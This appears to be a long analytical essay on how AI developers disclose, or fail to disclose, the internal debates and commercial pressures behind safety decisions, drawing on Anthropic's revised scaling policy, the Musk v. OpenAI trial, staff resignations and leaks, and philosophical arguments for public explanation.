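Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from 2023 and originally consisted of if-then commitments, which required the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced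 the policy with a third version that no longer contains this commitment.

Anthropic (2026) published a long explanation on the same day. One reason it gave was that the capability levels had proved much harder to measure than expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial finished.

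Anthropic also argued that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a report by RAND, a research institute, on protecting model weights from theft. RAND had concluded that security strong enough to stop the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

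In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The world might then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

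Anthropic explains its reasons well here and also discloses an option it rejected, which developers seldom do. It considered keeping the old structure but defining the higher levels of safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, and judged that this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

Anthropic was less direct about the outcome than about the reasons. Its announcement describes a restructuring and "more realistic unilateral commitments", and does not contain the word "pause". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* stated the outcome more bluntly, reporting that the company had dropped its pledge to pause. It also quoted an executive who had told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that the company told Business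 Insider the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Someone who read only the announcement would have had a weaker sense of how much competition mattered.

A company that cites competition may fear losing revenue, or it may believe that a world led by its rivals would be more dangerous. Anthropic gives the second reason. Either concern would lead it to drop the commitment, so the decision doesn't show which was stronger. In the new policy, Anthropic concedes that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", but it doesn't estimate what a pause would have cost or disclose whether anyone at the company had estimated it.

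Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gave more of the background in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change with a warning that the views are not the company's. He had pushed for the change for about a year, believing that commitments which seemed to bind Anthropic unilaterally were distorting its planning. He expected some people to be upset, and pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. Readers learn from his post who argued for the change and for how long. If a colleague spent that year arguing against it, their account would have been just as useful.

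The published criticism came from outside Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Readers commenting on Karnofsky's post on the forum LessWrong argued over an earlier text containing a promise to delay development "if needed". One commenter thought it would be strange if that had meant "unless other groups are not also delaying". Anthropic's explanation was detailed enough for these readers to dispute, but it did not persuade them that the company had kept its word.

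The new policy may eventually produce better disclosures than the disclosure that introduced it. It requires Anthropic to publish risk reports every three to six months and to explain in them its reasoning on whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. Anthropic may redact the public version for reasons that include legal compliance, intellectual property and privacy. In some circumstances, however, outside experts must read the report with few or no redactions and publicly review the company's reasoning and decision-making. They could notice if the public version left out an awkward argument. When the policy came out, none of Anthropic's models yet required such a review, though the company was running trials.

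Anthropic will also have many more decisions to explain. It had revised the policy four more times by July 2026, according to the changelog in version 3.4.

### General statements about money and values

Some disclosures describe a company's general thinking without explaining a particular safety decision. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic describes commercial success as central to its mission because revenue pays for research and gives the company influence over policy and industry norms. It also acknowledges that success brings competitive pressure, and says it must be willing to give up commercial success when the mission requires it. Anthropic adds that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI more cautiously and with less commercial pressure.

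These statements are unusual for a company to publish about itself, and they contradict any claim that money plays no part in what Anthropic does. But Anthropic could use them to justify almost any decision. It could say that an early launch brings in revenue to support the mission, and that a late one shows it is willing to give up revenue. To learn how much commercial pressure affects Anthropic's decisions, a reader would need an example of something it did differently because of that pressure.

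OpenAI gave more technical reasons for its October 2026 revision of the Model Spec. The company reorganised the document around five broad values and removed much of the detailed guidance on style because, it said, more capable models need to use judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. Readers can see what changed by comparing the old and new versions, but they can't tell which other values people proposed or whether anyone wanted to keep the removed rules. That information isn't in OpenAI's earlier description of how staff contribute to the Spec either, since it covers the usual procedure.

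### Outside grades for governance

A company will have few internal objections to publish if its employees are afraid to raise them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, considers this problem in its AI Safety Index. A panel of independent experts grades companies in several areas, including governance and accountability. The institute also examines companies' whistleblowing policies, which set out how staff can report dangers or wrongdoing and how the company protects them from retaliation.

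In the July 2025 edition, which covered seven companies, Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. Only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, which it did after journalists revealed that it made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise the company. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies, and again none scored above a C+.

OpenAI was the most open about its rules for whistleblowers, but the panel graded Anthropic higher on safety overall. Publishing a policy lets employees and outsiders know the rules, which is valuable, but it does not show whether anyone has used them. The testers who had doubts about GPT-4o were doing their ordinary jobs, not whistleblowing, and most disagreements about safety probably also arise in ordinary work.

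### Methods that developers have hardly tried

Developers could borrow several methods that other institutions routinely use to publish their disagreements, such as releasing minutes. The committee that sets interest rates at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, publishes minutes three weeks after each meeting. They summarise the arguments and indicate roughly how many people held each view, using words such as "most" or "a few". They name the members who voted against the decision but mostly leave out other names.

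A developer's launch committee could publish minutes, as the Federal Reserve's committee does. Minutes recording that a few participants preferred to wait, and why, would have answered several of the questions about the GPT-4o update without identifying any individual tester. However, the Federal Reserve's committee meets on a fixed schedule to decide much the same question each time. A developer's decisions come up irregularly, and people may settle them before any meeting, in messages and private conversations that the minutes would not cover.

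Developers could publish minority opinions written by the people who objected to a decision. United States Supreme Court justices who disagree with a ruling can publish their reasons alongside the majority's, and the majority often answers them, but the justices' discussions stay confidential. A system card could include a similar page where anyone who tested the model could object to its release and management could reply.

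But a tester can lose his job over a dissent, whereas a justice holds office for life. He may also own shares in the company, which a damaging opinion could make less valuable. Few testers would write frankly unless the company let them do so anonymously and promised not to edit the text. If no dissents were published, that could mean either that everyone agreed or that nobody dared to object.

Developers could publish a full record more easily after a delay. The Federal Reserve releases complete transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years, and economists have used them to study how the prospect of publication affects debate. Five years is a long time in AI, since ChatGPT is only four years old, so a developer could instead release the record of a launch decision when it retires the model. By then, much of the information would no longer help competitors or attackers.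 The record would come too late for anyone deciding whether to use that model, but it would help people judge how the company is likely to decide about the next one.

A company could also name the person who made the decision. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update attributes every decision to "we". Anthropic has gone a little further by giving one employee the title of Responsible Scaling Officer, a post that the first version of its policy created. The British government has a stricter rule for spending. If a department's most senior civil servant considers a minister's spending plan improper or poor value, the civil servant must object and ask for a written instruction. The minister can still go ahead but must sign the instruction, which the government normally publishes. A developer could adopt almost the same rule, requiring an executive who overrules the head of safety to do so in writing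 and under their own name.

The most direct evidence of how profit affects safety decisions would be a list of the safety measures a company had considered and rejected because of their cost. Companies have a reason not to publish one, because it would help anyone suing them after an accident. Yet some public bodies do something similar. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advises which treatments the health service in England should pay for. When it turns down a drug because the benefit is too small for the price, it publishes its reasoning and estimates, although it keeps some negotiated prices confidential. Patients refused a drug may be furious, but they can see what the institute thought it was worth and dispute the figure. Customers of the invented tax company could do the same if its list included the $5 million cost of switching off the deductions feature.

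## Internal debates revealed by lawsuits, leaks and former staff

AI developers have published few of their internal debates, but many have become public through involuntary disclosure, the release of information about a company that it did not choose to publish. In a lawsuit, each side can demand the other's emails and private notes, and lawyers can question witnesses under oath. Employees also leak messages to reporters, resign and explain why, write anonymously for newspapers, or complain to regulators.

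### The removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The staff had a financial reason to want him back, since OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion.

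Many people guessed that the directors had dismissed Altman over safety, because they ran a nonprofit whose mission was to develop AI for everyone's benefit. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the affair. In March 2024 OpenAI reported that the cause had been a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It published only a summary of the review. In May, Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, said in a podcast interview that he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor, the new chairman, responded by citing the review.

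The two accounts are compatible, because directors can't oversee safety if they can't believe what their chief executive tells them about it, even when no particular product alarms them.

Former directors and executives revealed more in spring 2026, when they testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Newsday, Toner described "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause, and said the process began when Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and leading scientist, confided his own concerns. Another former director, Tasha McCauley, listed lies and resistance to oversight among the board's worries. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she testified, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

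The most specific testimony about safety came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) relays her account that Altman incorrectly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". She also testified that he would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

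Altman denied on the stand that he had misled anyone in the company. He attributed his dismissal to "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" and said he was "not trying to deceive the board" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Several people who had worked closely with Altman gave similar accounts, some under oath, so the whole affair is hard to attribute to one misunderstanding. But some of his critics now compete with him. In April 2026 the *New Yorker* reported on memos in which Sutskever, Dario Amodei and other staff had recorded alleged deceptions by Altman. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) pointed out that both men later left to found their own AI companies. Murati also runs one. Rivalry is less likely to have biased the memos than the testimony, because Sutskever and Amodei wrote them while they still worked for OpenAI.

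All this is stronger evidence about Altman's candour than about the influence of money. Murati's account would fit an executive who misled a colleague about a safety review to bring in revenue sooner, to beat a competitor or to avoid an argument.

### Resignations, warnings and an anonymous article

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024. He wrote publicly that the company's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", a remark that TechTarget's *AI companies losing public trust in safety* quoted. OpenAI disbanded his group, the Superalignment team, after he left. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

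Leike also complained that his team had struggled to get computing power. This complaint is more useful than his line about shiny products because it can be compared with a specific promise. In 2023, OpenAI said it would give the team's work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The company could also use that capacity for commercial products, so if it published how much the team received, outsiders could measure how far it had put products first.

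Leike's criticism was unusual partly because OpenAI had put financial pressure on departing employees not to criticize it. Vox reported that same month that those who refused to sign a promise never to disparage the company risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it released former staff from the agreements. Because of those agreements, the earlier silence of other former employees was poor evidence that they had been content.

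In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, set up an anonymous way to report concerns, and not punish staff who go public after other routes fail. Six of the thirteen withheld their names. OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and said it already had an anonymous hotline.

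The letter contains little about particular decisions. Its authors were describing the conditions under which staff speak, and they had good reason not to reveal confidential details while asking for the right to do so. The following month the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements could deter staff from reporting to regulators. OpenAI answered that its policy protected their right to do so. (California has since given some safety staff legal protection.)

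Rosie Campbell gave a fuller account of leaving when she testified in Musk's case. She had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence, AI that can match or exceed people at a very wide range of tasks. She told the jury that the company had become less focused on research and more on commercial products. In 2024 it dissolved her team and offered its members other jobs, but she saw none that would let her continue the work. Under cross-examination, she agreed that commercial products needed huge amounts of computing power, which OpenAI got through deals with Microsoft, but she did not agree that OpenAI's mission necessarily needed it.

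People who leave are a biased sample of the staff. If a company loses its thirty most worried employees and keeps a thousand others, the public may hear only from those thirty. Those who leave may also join a competitor, as Leike did when he went to Anthropic. But the people who stay are a biased sample too, because they usually own shares and need to get on with their managers. When a company is accused of closing its safety teams, the people who worked on those teams are the most likely to know what it gave up. Campbell's testimony is therefore good evidence that OpenAI cut this work, but weaker evidence of why it did so.

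On 7 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, in a post that received 159 million views. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, credits the post with bringing the risk of human extinction to the centre of public conversation. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, thinks AI companies make poor messengers on the subject because critics can reasonably accuse them of marketing. That accusation is harder to make against someone who has just resigned from one.

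On 26 November 2026 the *Guardian* published an article by someone who wrote as one of the people developing the technology but, unlike Coxon and Leike, was anonymous, so readers cannot look up where the writer worked. According to its summary, reproduced in RealClearPolitics' *Trust Me, Big Tech Has Stopped Taking AI Safety Seriously* (2026), companies are neglecting trust, safeguarding and privacy in favour of "huge profit". Anonymity may let someone who still has a job to lose write more frankly, but it also prevents readers from checking whether the writer attended the relevant meetings or has a grievance. The summary names no company, so no particular company has to answer the accusation.

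### Amodei's message about Gulf investment

In July 2025 *WIRED* published a Slack message from Amodei to Anthropic's staff. He told them that the company would seek investment from Gulf states, including the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, and that this would probably enrich dictators. He wasn't happy about this, but he thought investors in the region could supply $100 billion or more, and that without this money Anthropic would find it much harder to keep developing the most advanced models. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

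The message showed a change of policy. A year earlier, CNBC had reported that Anthropic had ruled out taking Saudi money for national security reasons. Anthropic did not dispute that the message was genuine, and a spokesman repeated the company's view that frontier AI development should take place in the United States. In September 2025 Anthropic named Qatar's sovereign wealth fund among its new investors, so Amodei had described the company's intentions accurately.

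The leak is rare evidence of a chief executive weighing an ethical objection against money and choosing the money. It is also evidence that he explained the objection to staff who would have to live with the decision. The justification he gave them resembles the one Anthropic gives the public, that it needs commercial success to influence how the industry develops. The leak did not expose a false public story, as it would have if he had told staff that the real aim was to raise the share price.

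However, Amodei sent the message to the whole company, so it was hardly private. He predicted in it that outsiders would accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy, so he was already thinking about how the decision would look. He was also trying to persuade his employees, many of whom had joined because of the company's stated values. Any messages he wrote to his finance team would be better evidence of how the money figured in the decision.

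### Brockman's journal and the Musk trial

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, of enriching themselves by betraying its charitable mission. Musk's lawyers obtained a personal journal that Brockman had kept in 2017, when the founders were discussing whether to create a for-profit company.

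Brockman wrote in one journal entry that year, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Roytburg (2026) reported in *Musk vs. Altman* that Brockman also feared Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". In November 2017, Brockman wrote that it "would be nice to be making the billions". Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted from the journal in the January 2026 order that sent the case to trial.

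Brockman testified on 4 May 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested no money in it. According to Local News Matters, he explained the entry by saying that a billion dollars would have made all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether he had given back the other $29 billion, and Brockman conceded that he had not. His main defence was that OpenAI's nonprofit now owns a stake worth as much as $200 billion, which it can spend on its mission.

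OpenAI had already complained about how Musk's side used the journal. *The truth Elon left out* (OpenAI, 2026) prints several of the quotations beside longer passages from the same notes, and at least one comparison is damaging to Musk. His lawyers had written that he insisted OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". According to notes of the call, Musk wanted to work out how to turn the nonprofit into something that was an "essentially philanthropic endeavor and is B-corp or C-corp or something". A B-corp is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and a C-corp is an ordinary one, so the full sentence nearly reverses the meaning.

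Other passages are less clear. Musk's lawyers quoted a November entry in which Brockman wrote that the founders could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a B-corp three months later "then it was a lie". In the next lines, he drafted a more honest statement, that they had concerns and wanted to see how much money they could raise. He seems to have been talking himself out of making a false promise. But later in the entry he predicted that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". OpenAI answers that the founders never accepted Musk's terms and so made him no promise.

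OpenAI was selective too. Its post doesn't quote the entry about $1 billion, the hardest one to explain by the needs of the mission. And some of what it did print fits its own story badly. The company maintains that it needed a for-profit arm because a nonprofit could not raise enough, yet Brockman wrote that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". (He also expected OpenAI to need $10 billion eventually, so the two can be reconciled.)

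The longer notes help with the question of motive because they include Brockman's ranking of his options. His first choice was a B-corp with suitable control, his second a well-funded nonprofit, and his third for him and Sutskever to quit and do their "own thing". Someone who wanted only to get rich would probably not have put a nonprofit ahead of starting afresh, though in 2017 a new company might have seemed unlikely to make money. The ranking suggests that Brockman cared about OpenAI's work as well as getting rich. It can't show whether he would still have put the B-corp first if it had offered him no shares.

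The court did not rule on Musk's allegation that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission. On 18 May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) notes that the jury stopped at the first question on the verdict form. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the finding confirmed that the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), but the jury had decided only that Musk missed the deadline, not why he sued. Musk's side said it would appeal.

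Even a ruling on the merits might not have settled what most people care about, which is whether Brockman acted for money or for the mission. Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law, told Roytburg that Musk would have trouble showing fraud unless the founders had explicitly promised never to create a for-profit subsidiary. By that standard, the fraud claim would depend largely on what the founders had promised, whatever Brockman's motives were.

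### From private notes to a company's motives

Musk had motives of his own. Axios reported in *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) that he presented himself in court as a defender of AI safety against people who wanted to make money from the technology, while OpenAI argued that he had been content with a for-profit company as long as he expected to control it. He had also launched xAI, a for-profit competitor, before suing. His motives don't make the journal less authentic, but they affected which pages the public saw.

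Suppose two founders each keep 1,000 pages of notes, and one writes about getting rich on ten pages and the other on 300. A hostile lawyer could find ten striking quotations in either set, and a jury that sees only those ten can't tell which founder wrote about money more often. Opposing lawyers can add context, as OpenAI did, but they also choose which passages to quote. To learn how much money mattered to each founder, a reader would need all the notes or a random sample.

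Lawyers at a trial can also make an allegation sound like a finding. Molo asked an expert witness, David Schizer, to assume that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer, whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, answered that a board could not accept such conduct. The jury never decided whether the assumption was true.

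Brockman's private note about what would make him rich deserves more weight than a passing thought, because he returned to the subject in November and because he was helping to decide how OpenAI should be organised at the time. It shows that he thought about his own wealth while making a decision that affected it, but not how much the thought influenced him or whether the other founders shared it. In the notes OpenAI published, Sutskever said he "can be made happy in the non-profit world".

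Such notes are especially useful because nobody wrote them to impress the public. A sceptic can dismiss a developer's press release about the dangers of AI as advertising, but it is harder to dismiss the 2017 call this way. While discussing the company's structure with his co-founders, Sutskever suggested that OpenAI's mission might be to minimise "ex risk", or existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity. In the same call, Musk said that they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground". The conversation supports both the view that the founders believed in their mission and the view that they cared about appearances.

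Involuntary disclosure is also a poor basis for comparing companies. The public has seen far more of OpenAI's private records than of Google DeepMind's, mainly because a rich co-founder sued OpenAI and its board dismissed its chief executive. Google DeepMind's staff may have argued about money just as often. A company might have few leaks because it has little to hide, because its staff are loyal, or because it has good lawyers.

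### Public reaction

Musk apparently expected the trial to damage the defendants' reputations. OpenAI's lawyers alleged that shortly before it began, he texted Brockman that Brockman and Altman would soon be "the most hated men in America". The judge kept the message from the jury because the lawyers should have raised it while Musk was testifying.

Pollsters could show whether such revelations change opinion by asking the same question before and after. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, at Santa Clara University, polled 3,000 American adults in November 2023, the month of Altman's dismissal, and found that 55% believed AI companies were not considering ethics when developing the technology. A single poll can't show whether the dismissal changed that figure. When Leike resigned six months later, Irina Raicu, who directs the centre's internet ethics programme, told TechTarget that trust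 in AI companies was "probably at the lowest level" she had seen. That was an informed impression, and she was speaking just after Scarlett Johansson had accused OpenAI of copying her voice for ChatGPT, which OpenAI denied. Even with a poll taken that week, it would have been hard to separate the effect of Leike's resignation from that of Johansson's accusation.

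## Arguments that the public is owed this information

A company can owe people an explanation even if reading it would lower their opinion of the company. Three arguments for this duty are based on the risks developers impose on other people, how having an audience affects decisions, and the time society needs to prepare for dangerous AI. None of them depends on the popular claim that openness builds trust. They support publishing the reasons for decisions, but don't make a good case for publishing the minutes of internal discussions.

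### Imposed risk

One argument is that AI developers expose people to risks they never accepted, that anyone who does this owes those people reasons, and that nobody can judge the reasons without some record of the decision. Each of these premises can be disputed.

In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, attacked self-driving cars that Google was testing there, throwing rocks and slashing tyres. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his family complained that nobody had asked if they wanted "to be part of their beta test". In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) argue that the company wronged the family, even though the boy was unhurt, because it could expose them to danger at will and with impunity, while they had no say. Maheshwari and Nyholm call this domination, which means living at the mercy of someone else's unchecked power, however kindly that person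 uses it.

People who have never used a chatbot can be in the same position, for example if a criminal uses an AI model to break into their hospital's records. Developers don't always ask what risks the public would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI a score of zero on this point after finding no evidence that it had consulted the public or regulators. The review also quotes xAI's statement that watching people use its Grok model on X helps it find risks faster. Those users are testing the product, much as the people of Chandler were, although they chose to log in.

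One objection is that almost everything people do puts strangers at some risk. Drivers don't ask pedestrians for permission or send them a written explanation. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that the benefits of ordinary driving usually outweigh the wrong, but developers could say the same about AI, since they also promise enormous benefits. Their definition of domination offers a better answer, because it depends on how far people can control the power used over them. Drivers need licences, must obey speed limits and can go to prison for recklessness. A developer deciding whether a model is safe enough to release faces fewer checks, so its power over strangers is harder to justify.

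One argument that AI developers owe the public reasons, and not just safety or compensation, is that people have a right to know whether those with power over them are using it properly (Lazar 2022, *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*). Lazar imagines a town that secretly picks 1,000 residents as litter constables and keeps no record of its choice. When one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish, the passer-by can't tell whether the order carries any authority, and Lazar concludes that it carries none. Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects and options when they can't do the same in return, and releasing a model fits that definition even though it isn't an order.

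Other dangerous industries mostly answer to regulators rather than to the public. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, points out that the Federal Aviation Administration must approve a new aeroplane before it flies. Passengers never see the manufacturer's reasons and rarely complain. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, notes that the public is most vulnerable to plane crashes and drug side effects, while manufacturers and regulators are responsible for preventing them. For AI, the survey found comparable mechanisms "nascent or absent".

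The objection therefore limits the duty to explain but does not remove it. Airline passengers do not need the manufacturer's reasons because an agency has examined the aircraft and could have refused to approve it. If Congress gave an agency the power to block unsafe models, as September's Senate draft would have done, much of the duty to explain would pass to that agency. Until then, the developer's explanation is often the only one the public can get. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report safety information to government, other developers and civil society without publishing everything.

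A summary of the reasons might also be enough, without any record of the decision. Lazar accepts much of this objection. He argues that the powerful must be able to explain themselves when asked, but they needn't explain every decision, and describing the general system they use is often enough. The explanation only has to let a reasonably competent citizen judge whether power was used properly.

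A summary of a company's stated reasons lets readers judge whether those reasons are good, but not whether the company acted on them. Lazar's example is Robodebt, an automated system that sent thousands of Australians demands to repay welfare benefits. The government could truthfully have said in a summary that it was recovering overpayments. According to Lazar, a class action later revealed that the system averaged people's incomes, a method already deemed unconstitutional in the 1990s. The claimants needed evidence of how the system had reached its decisions, but the public didn't need to read all of it.

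The argument from imposed risk therefore supports publishing the reasons for a decision and the substance of any serious objection, and keeping a record that someone outside the company can inspect. A patient deciding whether to have an operation would want to know that a second surgeon had advised against it, and why, but she wouldn't need the surgeon's name or a transcript of the doctors' meeting.

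### Discipline

People who expect strangers to read their reasons may decide better, because they will avoid reasons they couldn't defend. This argument assumes that such reasons are usually bad ones. Immanuel Kant thought so, and in 1795 he proposed a publicity test for political acts, under which an act that affects other people's rights is wrong if its principle is incompatible with being made public. *Publicity* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2005) discusses one of his examples, a large state that plans to take over a small neighbour. If the large state announced its principle, the small states would unite against it.

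A developer would probably lose customers if it announced that its principle was to skip the last week of safety tests whenever a competitor was about to launch. But innocent plans, such as a police raid on the mafia, can also fail once they are public. The philosopher David Luban suggests that failure should count against a principle only if it comes about at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. Customers who left over the skipped tests would have such grounds, unlike criminals who fled before a raid.

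A harder problem is how much detail the principle should contain. "We weigh the benefits of each release against its risks" would survive publication at any company, even one that skips its tests. Passing Kant's test also proves little, because he meant it only to identify wrong principles. Anthropic openly explained why it would no longer promise to pause, and the new policy survived the criticism that followed, but that doesn't make the policy right.

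Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, rejected the idea behind the test. He thought it could be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly, since most people might misunderstand the principle and apply it badly. An executive might believe that an early release would prevent more deaths than it caused, but that the public would never accept the calculation. Luban answers that even if leaders and wise people are both few, it doesn't follow that the leaders are wise. The executive may have miscalculated, and secrecy would make the mistake harder to catch.

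The argument also assumes that an audience changes what people decide. John Stuart Mill thought that merely having to account for their conduct gives people a strong reason to act in ways they can decently explain. The political theorist Jon Elster describes a "civilizing force of hypocrisy". Speakers are reluctant to appear selfish in public, so they appeal to the common good even when they don't mean it. They then look opportunistic if they abandon the principle when it stops suiting them, and some come to believe in it.

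The evidence for Elster's account is mixed. Daniel Naurin studied industry lobbyists in the European Union and found that they talked more about their own interests in public than in private. Nina Eliasoph found something similar among activists. Neither group was deciding whether to release a product, so the results may not carry over to developers. OpenAI's conduct fits the account a little better, since the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra after publicly promising to let deception block a launch. Breaking that promise would have been embarrassing, but nobody outside the company knows whether this influenced the decision.

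Even if an audience improves decisions, a developer might not need a real one. Kant imagined an ideal, rational public, and he didn't require anyone to disclose their actual motives. In *A Theory of Justice* and later work, John Rawls developed Kant's idea in two ways. His doctrine of public reason holds that people should justify political power with reasons that all reasonable citizens could be expected to accept. His doctrine of public rules holds that people must be able to know and follow the rules. The philosopher Brad Hooker, in *Publicity in morality* (2010), traces the second doctrine from Kant to Rawls and describes it as a demand that moral rules be *suitable* for public acknowledgement. A company could check in private whether its rules and reasons were suitable.

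Luban doubts that private checking would work as well. He argues that the best way to make sure officials adopt policies that could withstand publicity is to make it more likely that the policies will have to withstand it. Developers who check their own reasons have an obvious conflict of interest. Peter Wildeford, who co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, made the same complaint about their safety commitments in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, saying that the companies "both do the homework and grade the homework".

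Rawls's doctrine of public rules also sets a standard that a company could not meet in private. Citizens must know the rules, know that others know them, and be able to verify how far people comply. If this applied to developers, they would have to publish their safety frameworks and some evidence that they follow them. However, Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of society, so anyone applying his doctrine to AI developers would first have to show that they have comparable power.

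G. A. Cohen objected that justice often requires only an honest effort. During the Second World War, the British expected everyone to "do his bit", though nobody could say exactly how much that was. Defenders of Rawls can reply that good faith is enough when a duty requires little sacrifice compared with the good it does, but that people who must make large sacrifices need some assurance that others are doing their part. A developer that delays a launch for safety may lose a great deal of money to a rival that doesn't, so it has its own reason to want proof that the rival is following the same rules.

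None of this requires a company to publish records of its meetings. Elster recommends that countries writing a constitution hold private discussions in committees, so that people can talk seriously, and public debate in the full assembly, so that any deal has to survive scrutiny. A developer could do much the same by arguing in private and then publishing reasons it has to defend. Publishing the internal arguments might make staff less candid and so undermine the serious discussion that privacy is meant to allow.

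### Preparation

Developers are usually the first to learn that an AI model has a dangerous ability, and defences against some of these abilities take time to build. If a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, health agencies would need to know before it went on sale. In 2025 Transformer reported that Google thought its Gemini model might reach a critical level of cyberattack capability within months. Hospitals and power companies could use that warning to fix weaknesses in their systems.

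Those whom a model could put at risk also need to know how the developer will respond. A hospital has much less time to prepare if the developer plans to release the model next month than if it plans to wait until defences are ready. This is a reason for developers to publish the level of risk at which they would delay a release, and what might persuade them to go ahead anyway.

A company that is unsure of its warnings has reason to publish the uncertainty along with them, because if it waits until it is certain, it may have to warn people after the danger has arrived. This responds to the objection that the warnings may be unreliable. For example, an outside analyst quoted by Transformer couldn't tell from OpenAI's published tests whether its o1-preview model met the company's own definition of high risk, and wasn't sure OpenAI could tell either.

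The general public's need for the warning is less clear, because most people can't act on it as a biosecurity expert can. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a reason in Time's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They pointed out that the leading AI companies all say society should decide AI policy democratically, but people can't deliberate about technology they don't know exists. They also feared that companies could build world-changing systems more or less in secret.

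Ball and Kokotajlo disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had just vetoed, but agreed on four measures that companies could adopt voluntarily or governments could require. First, a developer would tell the public when it observed a major new capability, as defined by its own safety plan. It wouldn't have to reveal how it had achieved the capability, and a government institute could make the announcement without naming the company.

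They also wanted developers to publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, which they thought people had a democratic right to know. Developers would also publish their safety cases, which are their arguments that their models will behave as intended or at least won't cause a catastrophe. Companies could remove sensitive details, and regulators wouldn't have to approve the arguments, but outside scientists could look for mistakes. The law would protect whistleblowers, with the provisions in the vetoed bill as a starting point.

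Developers and legislators have since adopted parts of all four proposals.

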